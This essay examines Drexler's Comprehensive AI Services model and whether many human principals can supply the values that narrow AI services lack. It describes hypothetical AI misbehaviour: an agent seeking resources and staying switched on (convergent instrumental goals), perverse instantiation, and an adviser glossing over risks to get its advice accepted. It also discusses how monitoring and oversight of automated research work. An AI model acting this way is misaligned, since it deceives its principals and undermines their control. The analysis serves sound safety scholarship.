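# Human principals as the source of the values that narrow AI services lack

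## AI services, their human principals and the problem of missing values

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of what very advanced artificial intelligence might look like. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer also known for his work on nanotechnology, developed it at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The model consists of a large and growing set of systems, each of which performs a limited task for somebody. Some of them build new systems. Together they have the abilities that earlier writers typically gave to a single machine, more capable than people, with its own goals and the means to act on them.

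Nobody knows how to describe what people care about completely enough for a powerful machine to act safely on the description alone. The model matters for AI safety because it may avoid this old problem by relying on people as much as on software. If each system does only a limited task, perhaps no system needs the whole description, and the people who choose the tasks can supply what the systems lack.

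Drexler wrote a series of Google Docs and shared them between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. The institute then issued them as a technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In some sections, Drexler responds to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the dangers of a single, enormously capable AI. The report's forty sections overlap, and Drexler apologises in the preface for shifts in terminology, so it helps to define a few terms first.

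### Services and principals

An AI service is a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources and time. Drexler's model case is translation, where the job ends once the text is translated. In his London talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described such a system as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. The system might draw on an enormous amount of knowledge, since understanding chemistry helps it translate a chemistry textbook and understanding human motives helps it translate a novel. Drexler argues that a translator could know more about the world than any person does and still do nothing except translate.

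A service can also be an agent. Drexler counts a self-driving car as an agent, meaning a system best understood as pursuing goals, with some planning and some contact with the world, because it plans a route, makes decisions and acts on its surroundings. It is also a service, because its task ends when the trip does. Developing new services is itself a service. Somebody asks for a capability, and development systems interpret the request, propose designs, and build, test and later upgrade the product. The set of services is "comprehensive" because together they can produce whatever system people next ask for, so no single system has to be able to do everything.

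A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts and whose instructions it follows. For example, a publisher that orders a translation of a textbook is the translator's principal. The term comes from economics and law, where a principal delegates authority to an agent, as shareholders do to managers or citizens to their representatives. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) applies the idea to AI, with the user, designer or company as the principal and the AI system as the agent. LaCroix also counts people whom a system merely affects as principals. The narrower meaning suits Drexler's proposal better because the proposal depends on people who give instructions, and people affected by a decision may never have had the chance to give any.

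Economists call anyone who acts for a principal an "agent", so even a translation service is an agent in their vocabulary, though not in Drexler's. It is also easy to confuse the human principal with a service's immediate client, which is often another program. A planning service may call a mapping service, which calls an image-recognition service, and no person reads what passes between them. The human principal may be several steps removed from most of the work done on their behalf.

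### AGI agents, sovereigns and value loading

Drexler contrasts his model with the artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single AI system with general abilities that pursues its own open-ended goals in the world. Suppose someone gives a very capable learning system free access to the internet, rewards it for making money, and puts no checks in place. Making money has no natural stopping point, and the system could make more by gaining computing power, staying switched on, and keeping competitors out of the way. Bostrom called such aims convergent instrumental goals because a system could be expected to adopt them in pursuit of almost any large final goal. Drexler replies that they would only hinder a bounded service. For example, a translator that spent its time acquiring resources would be slower and more expensive.

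Bostrom uses "sovereign" for an AI that people have authorised to pursue broad, long-term goals without approval of each step. He contrasted it with a "genie", which carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign can have a modest role. *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of an AI that holds down an office job and does not seek to control the world. An AI that runs a firm's purchasing for years, without anyone approving individual orders, would also qualify. Bostrom thought the line between genies and sovereigns was a fine one. A sufficiently sweeping command leaves a genie with about as much discretion as a sovereign.

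Anyone building a sovereign needs to get its goals right through value loading, which means building a complete enough account of human values into an AI system that people can trust it to act on that account alone. *The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes how this could go wrong. Developers show a learning system pictures of happy, smiling people and label them as good. At first the system makes people smile, and the method appears to work. Later, when it is far more capable, it covers everything within reach with microscopic smiley faces, because what its training specified was not quite what the developers wanted.

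Bostrom considered several ways to load values, including writing them out by hand, breeding digital agents by artificial selection, and rewarding a system for good behaviour. *Superintelligence 20*, a later part of the same guide, gives the argument that timing makes all of them harder, because an unintelligent system may be unable to represent human values at all and a superintelligent one may resist any attempt to change its goals. The guide also quotes Ernest Davis, who was not persuaded and thought that understanding ordinary human ethics was among the easier problems facing AI. He proposed naming a group of admirable dead people and instructing the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

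A questioner at the London talk asked whether aligning an AI with human values would still be a problem in a world of AI services. Drexler doubted that the problem would remain in anything like its old form, which assumes that one AI decides what the future looks like and so had better understand what we want, would want, or should want. Someone offering a service asks the customer a smaller question: "What do you want to do?" The customer answers with a task that has an end, and the service then has to carry it out without stupidly causing damage that the customer would not have wanted. Drexler regarded that as a much narrower problem.

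### From separate models to general ones

Part of this picture is now out of date. Drexler expected that services as different as translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy would, or readily could, run on substantially distinct systems. He saw little to gain from training one undifferentiated system to both make witty conversation and drive a car. Efficiency also seemed to favor separate systems, because unused abilities cost money. An efficient translator would never plan a vehicle's path, just as a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Many readers imagined a separate model for each task in the economy, trained from scratch and no larger than the task required.

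The month after the report appeared, the AI company OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model, and the field went in another direction. Developers now train a foundation model, a single very large model, on a wide range of text and other data, then adapt it to particular jobs with some further training or just written instructions. Because the first step is very expensive and the second is cheap, it makes little sense to start again for each task.

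How much this damages Drexler's model is disputed. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 exchange on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that the report came slightly too early to take account of foundation models and that its core should be updated rather than abandoned. Another was more critical, arguing that Drexler had depicted a modular world in which people combine AI products much as they combine software today, but that three big laboratories had instead produced three big models, whose countless copies share the same memories and much the same values. The first participant replied that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was still a bounded service and did not plot with its other copies. They added that human assistants are general too, yet human work is still divided into jobs.

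Drexler has since acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, and that one general technology now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. He takes this as evidence that generality makes specialisation easier, because a general model needs little adjustment for a narrow role. He has also conceded that general systems which act as agents now look easier to build than he had thought, which fits less well with the original report.

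By late 2026 people routinely use general models as agents. Given a goal, the model plans, works with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and returns a result. In software, that result is often work that would have taken a skilled person a day or more. For larger jobs developers run teams of agents, and Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* treats orchestrating many task-focused parts as central to where AI development has gone.

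The word "service" therefore no longer refers to a particular piece of software. The same model may translate a textbook for one principal while it checks invoices for another, and each service is defined by its role: the task, the instructions, the available tools and information, and the point at which the work stops. The model also brings default values from its training to every role, so a service today has more values of its own than the translator Drexler had in mind.

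### The missing-values problem

Suppose a company uses AI services for nearly all the work of opening a lithium mine. One service surveys the deposit. Others design the processing plant, plan the truck routes, draft the permit applications and negotiate with buyers. Each finishes on time, stays within its budget and does what the company asked. A few years later the mine is profitable, but the aquifer that supplied the town below it is dry. No service had been assigned to protect the town's water. The plant-design service had treated water as a quantity to keep under a legal limit, and the permit service had treated it as a box to fill in on a form.

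An unbounded optimizer is a system that pursues one objective as far as it can, with no limit of time, resources or scope. If a single unbounded optimizer ran the whole project with the objective of producing as much lithium as possible, it would also drain the aquifer, because nothing in its objective counts against doing so. The two cases differ in many ways that matter to an engineer, and the optimizer would presumably not stop at one aquifer, but they would look much alike to the people in the town.

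Many narrow systems together may affect the world as much as one unbounded optimizer, but none of them contains values that specify what the combination should avoid. This missing-values problem differs from value loading, the problem of getting an adequate account of human values into one system, because here nobody has tried to put such an account into any system.

Drexler does not dispute that the effects could be large. He writes that combinations of services could reproduce the behaviour of a unitary AGI system, that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He also expects the organisations that employ AI services to actively pursue resources and influence, even if no individual service does. Bostrom had made a similar observation about his own categories. As *Superintelligence 15* summarises it,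 genies and sovereigns can more or less emulate one another, so choosing between them makes little difference to what people could ultimately do.

Narrow AI services lack the relevant values mostly because people built them that way, and for good reasons. When developers optimise a system for one bounded task and try to limit computation, they remove any modelling and planning the task doesn't need. Drexler thinks this makes the system safer, since a system with little capacity to reason about the wider world has little capacity to form perverse plans in it. But it also leaves a plant-design service with no reason to consider a town's drinking water.

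More knowledge would not by itself supply the missing values. A general model that designs the plant may have been trained on thousands of pages about droughts and ruined wells, and may predict quite accurately how the townspeople would feel. Yudkowsky traces the difficulty to David Hume, who noticed in 1739 that writers slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. In modern terms, a system's preferences contain information that its picture of the world does not. Facts about what people value change what a system does only if its training or instructions make those facts bear on its choices.

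Drexler allows for this, writing that strong optimisation will tend to reduce unwanted side effects if the objective penalises effects that matter to people. In the case of the mine, somebody has to include a penalty for draining the aquifer. An AGI agent with fully loaded values would do so unprompted. In a world of services, the principals must do it, and they decide whether to dig at all, what to ask of each service, and which plans to send back. Whether that is good enough depends on several premises about what bounded tasks require and what people can be counted on to notice.

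## The argument that many human principals supply the values

Drexler never sets the argument out in numbered steps. Pieces of it turn up in different parts of the 2019 report, and put together they come to this:

1. An AI service with a bounded task needs only the values that bear on that task.
2. People supply judgment at each task with serious consequences, deciding what is worth doing and what is unacceptable.
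3. Together these judgments cover what matters, and they add up to an acceptable whole.
4. People keep this role as the services improve.

If all four premises hold, AI services could do whatever an AGI agent could do, with results people can live with, even though no system contains a full account of human values, so nobody would have to solve value loading first.

Drexler asserts premise 1 outright. One of his section headings reads "Automating biomedical R&D does not require defining human welfare". He asserts premise 2 only for particular kinds of work. In medical research, for example, he thinks investment decisions, experiments on living subjects and clinical use all call for strong human oversight. The argument requires the same to be true of every consequential task, a generalisation he doesn't quite make. He presents premise 4 as a forecast that senior decision makers will keep their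 authority unless somebody forces them out.

Premise 3 is a reconstruction, and with it the argument claims more than Drexler does. He comes closest to it in the preface, where he suggests that problems about what AI systems might choose to do are relatively tractable, which leaves questions of "what humans might choose to do with their capabilities". He doesn't claim there that people will choose well. Elsewhere he warns that AI services will have enormous scope to please the people they harm, and that the remedies raise questions which may be intractable. The conclusion still depends on premise 3, because in the lithium mine example the aquifer ran dry even though every task was bounded and the company chose each one.

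### Curing cancer with one system or with many

Drexler discusses at length a case from *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. In it, someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. The instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, building robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people to experiment on. Whoever wrote it could forbid kidnapping too, but the list of things to forbid has no obvious end.

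Drexler begins his reply with how people organise medical research now. Developing even one treatment or diagnostic test typically takes many kinds of expertise. He lists roles in scientific research, research direction, clinical practice and oversight, and expects that AI systems could eventually automate the full range of technical and managerial tasks. He doesn't say which values each role contributes, but they aren't hard to infer.

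| Who decides | A value judgment they make | What a single system would have to contain instead |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | Whether a rare childhood cancer deserves money that could go to a common one | A ranking of diseases, and of cancer research against other uses of the money |
| Project managers | Whether a promising result justifies more animal experiments and more risk to staff | A rate of exchange between knowledge and the cost of getting it |
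| Physicians | Whether to recommend a harsh treatment to a frail person | A standard of care that allows for individual cases |
| Patients | Whether three more months of life are worth the nausea | Each patient's own weighting of time against comfort |
| Regulators | How much evidence of safety to demand while people wait for a drug | A tolerable level of risk, and a view on who should bear it |
| Legislatures | What no researcher may do to anyone, and who pays for treatment | An account of rights and of fair distribution |
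| Citizens' groups | Which harms the other deciders have neglected | Concern for people whom nobody consulted |

A single system would need all the values in the last column, in a form that let it trade them off against each other. Each person in the first column needs far fewer. For example, a patient deciding about nausea doesn't need a theory of drug approval. A service that predicts how a protein folds needs hardly any of these values.

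The example combines two safeguards, the limited reach of each service and human judgment. Limited reach is most of the reason the danger of kidnapping goes away. A protein-folding service has no means of abducting anyone, and its task doesn't require it, while a service that recruits volunteers for a trial has to follow consent rules that people wrote. But a person has to make the choice between three months and nausea, because no limit on a machine's reach will settle it. Premise 1 relies on limited reach and premise 2 on human judgment.

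It is harder to identify a human principal who would decide how far the laboratories spread across the biosphere. Funders and project managers might approve each one on its merits without anyone deciding on the total. A legislature could step in if it noticed in time, but whether it would is a question for premise 3.

Drexler points out that law, regulation and institutional rules usually require human oversight in medicine, and he calls oversight "part of the task". A company gains little by skipping the regulator if it then can't legally sell the drug. This is a good answer for medicine, but medicine is a favourable case because it has ethics boards, licensing bodies and consent forms, many of which were introduced after researchers committed serious abuses. A company that uses AI services to design a video feed faces far fewer people whose job is to raise objections.

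Drexler found it difficult to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research as a single task for one generic system to learn. General models have made that easier to imagine, which weakens this part of his case, but the table doesn't depend on how many models there are. An ethics board can reject a proposal whether one model drafted it or forty did. Drexler advises avoiding general problems of value alignment until someone has solved them.

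### Dispersed knowledge and the market analogy

The idea that a complicated society can work without an all-knowing planner is much older than AI. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked whether one central authority could run an economy well. Knowledge of the available resources and of everyone's preferences is scattered among separate people, in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. If a single mind had all of it, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic, but no single mind ever does.

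Much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind was more ordinary than scientific knowledge. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone next week. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and it is lost in statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that planners must somehow leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

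That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices provide that information. If a source of tin fails, the price of tin rises, and tens of thousands of people use less of it or switch to substitutes. This happens without anyone surveying the whole market or giving an order, and perhaps only a handful of people know what happened to the supply.

Most of this is about facts, but Hayek's remark that people use resources for "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know" connects it to values. The patient weighing three months against nausea has this kind of knowledge. An AI model trained on thousands of patients' accounts might predict the answer quite well, which no planning board could have done in 1945. But some patients don't know the answer until they have to choose, so nobody can collect it in advance. Writing on VoxEU about a 2017 paper,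 Bowles and colleagues dispute part of Hayek's account but think his critique applies with greater force now that information is so central to economic life.

Drexler was using this argument long before he wrote about AI services. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) quoted Hayek repeatedly and applied his reasoning to software. They proposed systems in which programs pay each other for processor time, memory and services. Each program passes its costs on to whatever it serves, so the user at the end of the chain pays for everything used on their behalf. They argued that because knowledge of priorities was spread among thousands of programmers, an operating system with fixed rules would waste a great deal in a large, varied network, and local decisions guided by prices could do better.

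Miller and Drexler also expected that consumer choice would make such a system serve human purposes, possibly better than anything programmers could plan, and that human minds would judge its success. The system as a whole would typically have no goals. This idea is a recognisable precursor of the AI services model.

Most of what the paper takes from Hayek, though, is his point about facts and resources. The paper is mainly about how processor time is allocated, and human values enter only when somebody buys a service or declines to. Miller and Drexler also note that once programs are competent to judge success, they can hire humans to serve the programs' needs.

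A more basic limitation of prices is that they reflect what buyers want and can pay for. A treatment for a cancer found mostly in poor countries may matter enormously to patients but create little demand. In a companion paper, *Comparative Ecology* (1988), Miller and Drexler describe the profit motive as doing what people want, as shown by their willingness to pay. They add that it also rewards cheating customers when this won't hurt the firm's reputation.

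The same paper acknowledges that human markets suffer from negative externalities, which are harms such as air pollution that fall on people outside the transaction. Markets also provide too few public goods, such as national defence, which benefit people whether or not they have paid for them. For externalities, at least, *Comparative Ecology* answers that a computer contains nothing like air or water, and that every piece of memory can have an owner who charges for it. That answer isn't available to services that design mines or drugs, because their work can harm things outside the computer, such as the town's aquifer, which the 1988 papers could leave out of the problem.

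So the market analogy gives good reason to think that people can coordinate very complicated work without any single mind holding everyone's goals, but little reason to think that every important goal will be represented. Drexler's cancer example is stronger than a pure market in this respect, because it includes regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups, whose job is largely to deal with what prices leave out. It is uncertain whether they do this well, and Miller and Drexler had no great faith in politics either. They thought that elections reward politicians who do what voters want, but also those who lie or sell out to special interests when that wins votes.

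### One system with complete values

Drexler argues that the hard part is "aligning specific, useful behaviors with diverse and changing human goals", and that building a single system with a complete and correct account of human values wouldn't make this any easier. The system would still have to do it, and for every task at once, from one set of goals that motivated all the useful actions and no others.

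The cancer patient's case shows why. Even a system with complete values would have to find out whether this patient wanted the three months, because a general commitment to respecting patients' wishes doesn't specify what those wishes are. It would have to find out again if a bad week changed the patient's mind.

Drexler also objects on political grounds to a scenario familiar from earlier writing on superintelligence, in which an extremely powerful agent takes control of the world and optimises the future according to human values. To him, it seems impossible to define those values in a way that people would generally accept, or to build a system that they would trust with the job. Any attempt to take control would also probably provoke other powerful actors to pre-empt it.

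Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, draws on this part of Drexler's report and argues that trying to give an autonomous AI human values would "substitute a technical project for a social one". People have always had trouble aligning their values with each other's, and building an agent passes that problem to its programmers. For example, if a country is split over research on human embryos, the programmers have to settle the same dispute among themselves to decide which view to build into the machine.

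The objection is persuasive against a system that acts on a fixed account of human values, but weaker against one that asks people what they want. Bruiger mentions a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to build uncertainty into AI systems, so that they hesitate and consult people before doing something adverse to human purposes. One very powerful system of this kind could ask the patient about the nausea and the legislature about the embryos. It would then draw on many people's judgments too, and the remaining difference from Drexler's model would be how much power is concentrated in one system. Separate services can check each other's work, although that advantage shrinks if the same model fills every role.

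Even if the comparison fully holds, it shows only that a single system would serve people who disagree no better than many services would; both approaches could fail. Drexler acknowledges that many of the questions first raised about AGI agents still arise among services, in a setting he calls "perhaps more tractable".

### The service that allocates the others

Premise 1 looks most plausible when the task is translation and least plausible when the task is to decide what all the other services should do. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, challenges it on this point in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after a number of conversations with Drexler. He sees a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

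Ngo gives writing his critique as an example of a task that is hard to divide among services. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that did the writing. He accepts that an advanced AI might well have parts, but argues that insisting on parts whose roles people can specify or even comprehend would greatly reduce performance, because systems that learn their own internal structure tend to perform better. If the roles needn't be comprehensible, the word "service" loses its meaning, since each lobe of a human brain would count as one.

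The dilemma has changed since 2019, because a general model can now read Drexler's whole report and write the critique. Developers therefore have much less need to build difficult combinations of weak services, but they still have to make powerful services safe. Premise 1 concerns what a bounded task *needs*, so even if it is true, we can infer little from it about a general model that performs the task with default values of its own.

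Ngo's other objection concerns the allocating service, which he calls an overseer. To handle new tasks, it would have to choose among the other services and combine them, which seems to require a broad understanding of the world. It would probably also need to run for as long as its plans took, so that it could carry them out and monitor them. If such a service had goals of its own, it could use all the others to pursue them. (Ngo expects firms to remove human decision makers for the sake of efficiency as well, but that is an objection to premise 4.)

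The allocating service is a problem for premise 1 even if it behaves perfectly. Suppose it has to divide a research budget between leukaemia, prevention and the care of dying patients. To do that alone, it needs to know what each is worth, so the values relevant to its task include much of the last column of the table. As a task gets broader, premise 1 remains true but becomes less useful, because the values relevant to the task come closer to a full account.

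Drexler answers that coordination can itself be a set of services. A complex service can consist of more specialised ones, some of which coordinate the others. He also thinks that a unified agent only looks simpler because its complexity is hidden. Whatever lets it combine its abilities must be equivalent to a range of services and the mechanisms that coordinate them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would respond by dividing the overseer into bounded services, and wrote that their real disagreement would then be about how well the divided version would compete.

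The work of allocating the research budget might be divided among four services. One proposes three ways to split the money, another criticises the proposals, and a third estimates how many patients each would help, and how. The funder picks one of the proposals, and in June a fourth service reports on progress. Each service stops when its task is done. None of them has to settle whether leukaemia matters more than the care of the dying, because the funder decides that. Drexler recommends something similar for strategic advice, where an AI system would offer a set of good options without reducing their costs, benefits and risks to a single score.

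This seems to me workable in principle, but it leaves two gaps. Even with a time limit of an hour, a service can produce a ten-year programme with something terrible in year six, so somebody has to read the programme closely enough to notice. Deciding which options to propose also involves values, because the funder can't pick a split that no service proposed. Premise 1 is therefore sound for narrow tasks, but for broad ones it holds only if people actually make the judgments that premise 2 assigns to them.

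### Systematic gaps

People leave things out, even when they are conscientious. How much this matters for premise 3 depends on why they do it.

Much of the appeal of relying on many human principals is that a group can catch a problem that most of its members would miss. Suppose that fifty people review a cancer trial, and each has a 90% chance of overlooking a particular hazard. If their oversights are independent, the chance that all fifty miss it is 0.9^50, or about half of one percent. The group is quite reliable even though each reviewer is careless, provided that someone who notices the hazard can get the others to listen.

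Now suppose that traces of the drug will pass through patients into rivers, and that the review form covers only effects on patients. All fifty reviewers may miss the hazard for the same reason. Let *s* be the chance that a shared cause like this stops every reviewer from raising the hazard, and let *p* be the chance that any one of *n* reviewers misses it otherwise. If those other oversights are independent, the chance that nobody raises the hazard is *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*ⁿ. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but not the first, so if *s* is 20%, no number of reviewers will bring the risk below 20%.

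A systematic gap is a consideration that principals as a group predictably fail to express, so adding more people in the same position does not restore it. An omission counts only if someone could have predicted it from what these people know or stand to gain, not if it merely looks obvious in hindsight. Giving the town below the lithium mine a say over the plant's design might well close the gap, because it would add principals in a different position.

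A law or a developer's default values might also prevent the harm. But then the missing value would not have come from the principals who chose the tasks, and premise 3 is that their judgments cover what matters. If those judgments systematically miss even one important thing, the premise is false, however many people take part.

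## How values enter when people choose, specify and correct tasks

Premise 2 requires people to supply judgment at each consequential task, and they could supply it at several points during the task. Drexler expects people to develop AI services roughly as they develop other complicated products, rather than confront a finished AGI and have to state the right goal from scratch. They decide on a function, design a system, test it, use it, collect feedback and upgrade it, often going back to an earlier stage when something turns out badly. He counts helping people guide this process as one of the services AI can provide.

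### One task from request to revision

Suppose a city wants an AI service to plan routes for its snowploughs. The council makes the first judgment before any system exists, when it spends money on ploughing that could have gone to buses. It also decides to automate route planning and to leave road closures to the police. An AI development service may suggest extra features, but the council doesn't have to accept them.

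The roads manager then specifies the task. Drexler writes that conventional objectives have bounds on their purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. Setting each of these bounds involves a value judgment, whether or not the manager notices it.

| Bound | What the manager specifies | The value judgment in it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Clear the average street as soon as possible after the snow stops | Every street counts the same, and pavements don't count |
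| Scope | Send routes to drivers, with no power over parking | Residents shouldn't lose a parking space because a machine decided it |
| Resources | Forty ploughs and a fixed overtime budget | A clear road isn't worth an exhausted driver |
| Side effects | No salt beside the reservoir | Drinking water matters more than grip on that road |

The manager can put all this in ordinary language. Drexler points out that developers of translation systems never formally define translation, because the training data, the measure of success and the resource limits already convey the task. A good development system would also ask questions. If the manager says hospitals come first, it might ask whether that includes a dialysis clinic, which the manager hadn't thought about.

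People can pass some values to a system without stating them. Experienced snowplough drivers may slow down at crossings to avoid burying the kerb, and a system that learns by watching them can pick up their aims as well as their methods. Drexler cites research on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's objective from the person's actions and teaching. But the same data also includes the drivers' bad habits. If they skip a narrow street because the parked cars are a nuisance, the system may infer that the street doesn't matter.

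Next, the manager has to choose a design. In Drexler's sketch of a design service, one layer handles the conversation with the client and another turns it into technical requirements. Below them, a core process repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. It might go through 100,000 route plans in a night and show the manager four. The manager still makes a real choice among the four, but the scoring rule has already eliminated the other 99,996. Anything the manager left out of the specification did not affect which plans were eliminated, unless the service supplied it by default.

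People who test a service have to judge which failures matter. When the service replays last winter's storms, one version may reach a fire station twenty minutes late and another may reach a cul-de-sac three hours late, and someone has to decide which is worse. Drexler proposes having other AI systems look for weaknesses, for example by searching for the kind of storm that cuts off the hospital. People would still have to decide whether a storm that comes once in forty years justifies ten more ploughs.

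After it snows, residents complain about the plough service. Drexler notes that a service with many users can learn centrally from all of them, so that each benefits from the others' corrections. If 300 cities use the plough service and each reports ten errors a winter, every city benefits from 3,000 corrections. This works well for facts, such as that bridges freeze before other roads. It works less well for priorities, because one city may want school streets cleared before shopping streets and another may not. A complaint that the plough came too late could concern a factual error or a city's priorities, and the developer has to work out which before applying the correction everywhere.

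An upgrade raises the earlier questions again. The new version may clear the city 12% faster by leaving the steepest streets until last, and the city will notice only if somebody compares the two versions on more than speed. If upgrades install automatically, the developer decides for the council whether to accept that change. We would need evidence to know whether a busy roads manager would use all these opportunities.

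### Participation, guidance and monitoring

These judgments take time, and competition might lead people to skip them. Drexler partly answers this worry by distinguishing three kinds of human involvement in research and development. Participation means acting inside the process, which may then have to wait for a person. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means observing the process, including its information flows, its resource use and the capabilities of what it delivers, so that people can step in if something looks dangerous.

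Suppose an automated laboratory tests new training methods by running 5,000 small experiments a day and using the results to choose the next day's. If a researcher had to spend two minutes approving each experiment, one day's experiments would need about 167 hours of approvals. This kind of participation would bring the laboratory nearly to a halt. The experiments can continue, however, while people give guidance or monitor the work. A researcher gives guidance by reading the results on Friday and asking for methods that use less memory, and a colleague monitors by watching for unexplained use of computing power. Drexler concludes that developers could run basic AI research at its maximum speed and still keep the human roles that safety may depend on.

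The argument depends on his definition of basic research as work on algorithms, training methods and research tools. He says this work need not affect the world directly, in which case correcting a mistake can usually wait until Friday. This is less certain if the experiments involve capable agents with access to outside networks, since an experiment could then do harm before anyone deploys what it produces. Monitoring also protects people only if they can stop the process, and stopping it causes delay. The claim is most convincing for weeks in which nothing alarming happens.

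Drexler explicitly excludes world-facing applications, such as snowploughs, drugs and mines, from this argument. These affect people directly, and he expects many of them to need repeated rounds of development with extensive human involvement. They are the consequential tasks that premise 2 is about, so the point about research speed does little to support that premise.

He argues that oversight is part of the work in applications, much as he did for medicine. A plough service that consulted nobody would finish its plan sooner, but the plan would be worse. This argument is strong when the people consulted also pay for the service, but weaker when consultation would mostly benefit others, such as pedestrians.

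### Approval models

People can't answer every question a service might ask them. Drexler's main way to save their attention is the approval model, which is trained to predict which actions and outcomes people would approve or disapprove of. He draws on Stuart Russell's remark that nearly everything people have written describes somebody doing something and somebody else having an opinion about it. The training data could therefore include news, history, novels, legal codes, court records, advice columns, sitcoms and moral philosophy. Developers could also challenge the public to fool the model with difficult cases, so that it learns from situations nobody has written about yet.

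The model would be useful mainly as a source of defaults. The roads manager never said that ploughs shouldn't pile snow against the doors of a nursing home, but almost anyone would object, so the model can rule such routes out. Drexler wants these predictions used to raise concerns the client has overlooked, include features people normally expect, and remove options whose predictable effects are bad enough. Some of the resulting constraints would be hard limits, while a large enough benefit could outweigh others.

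He connects this with two lines of safety research. Stuart Armstrong's work on low-impact AI aims to minimise significant side effects. This requires knowing which effects people regard as significant, and a model of approval contains that information. Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, whose actions depend on what a person would approve of. In a new situation, a general model of approval could help such an agent interpret the few approvals the person has given.

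Drexler proposes that the service consult a person when people will probably care about an action but it is unclear whether they would approve. He expects a model to predict more reliably whether people will care about something than whether they will approve of it. Hardly anyone cares which of two ploughs leaves the depot first, so the service doesn't need to ask. People do care about the nursing home, but their disapproval is easy to predict, so there is no need to ask about that either. Ploughing under the windows of a hospital ward at 3 a.m. wakes the patients but keeps the ambulances moving. A model could be quite sure that people would care about this without knowing which they would prefer, so the service should ask. Developers can use the answer as training data, so that the service asks less often in future.

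The rule is efficient, but it depends heavily on predicting people's concern correctly. If the model wrongly predicts that people will be indifferent, the service won't ask them, and they won't learn that there was anything to decide. Drexler also distinguishes predicting an event from predicting what people would think of it. An approval model does only the second, for the effects it is given, so it offers little protection against effects that nobody foresaw.

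Approval models fit awkwardly into the larger argument. AI services were attractive largely because none of them needs a full account of human values, yet an approval model's whole job is to represent those values broadly. Still, building one is less demanding than value loading. An approval model predicts opinions and doesn't act on them. It can also be wrong or unsure about many things, as long as it recognises many of the hard cases and passes them to a person. An AI system that has to act solely on its own account of human values can't hand over hard cases in this way.

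These differences matter less as tasks get broader. Drexler thinks that criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars and intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. He accepts that the classic problems of value alignment return for those broad tasks. He hopes that concrete models of what people find acceptable would still reduce some of these problems, such as perverse instantiation, in which a system satisfies the wording of a goal in a way nobody wanted. The models would also have to represent disagreement, including people's disapproval of each other's preferences. If a model predicts that 70% of residents would approve of clearing the business district before the suburbs, the council still has to decide what it owes the other 30%.

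If many services share one approval model, it can also cause them all to miss the same problems, and adding reviewers doesn't fix this. If the model underrated pedestrians' concerns, the services that design, test and monitor the routes would all err in the same direction.

To some extent, approval models have since arrived without anyone having to build them separately. In a note to *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks*, posted in the weeks after GPT-4 appeared, Drexler suggests that large language models can provide the predictions he described in 2019, for use by agents and by systems that evaluate plans. This makes approval models much easier to obtain, but it also means that the same model may design the plough routes and predict what people would think of them.

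### Advice that leaves the choice to the principal

A person who asks an AI system for advice keeps little control if the system is very good at getting its advice accepted. Drexler's remedy is a neutral adviser, which developers optimise only for *v*, the value of an option if the principal carries it out. An adviser optimised for results would instead maximise *p* × *v*, where *p* is the probability that the principal accepts the option and rejection counts as worth nothing.

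Suppose option A is worth 10 and the principal would accept it with probability 0.5, while option B is worth 6 and the principal would accept it with probability 0.95. The first adviser pushes B, because 0.95 × 6 is 5.7 and 0.5 × 10 is 5.0. The neutral adviser recommends A.

Pushing B takes account of what the principal will actually do, but *p* depends partly on what the adviser says. If the first adviser can raise the chance of the principal accepting A above 0.57 by glossing over a risk, A becomes the better option to push, and at 0.9 pushing it is worth 9.0. A higher *p* raises this adviser's score whichever option it pushes, so optimisation favours distorting the costs and benefits. The neutral adviser's score doesn't include *p*, so it gains nothing by misleading the principal.

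In this example, a principal who hears only about A from a neutral adviser gets 5.0 on average, less than the 5.7 from the pushier adviser. Drexler's preferred arrangement, in which the adviser sets out several options, can remove this disadvantage. If the principal considers A first, and someone who rejects A is still 95% likely to accept B, the average is 5.0 + 0.5 × 5.7, or 7.85.

Developers could also measure *v* badly. If they score an adviser by the outcomes of people who followed its advice, a punishing exercise plan might score very well because only fit people attempted it. Drexler reasons that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, doesn't depend on how probable the action is. That holds if *v* is the value of the plan to this particular principal, but an average over whoever accepted the plan can be quite different.

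Somebody also has to decide that option A is worth 10. Drexler avoids a single score by using Pareto criteria, under which an adviser discards an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. For the snowploughs, the adviser might compare three plans.

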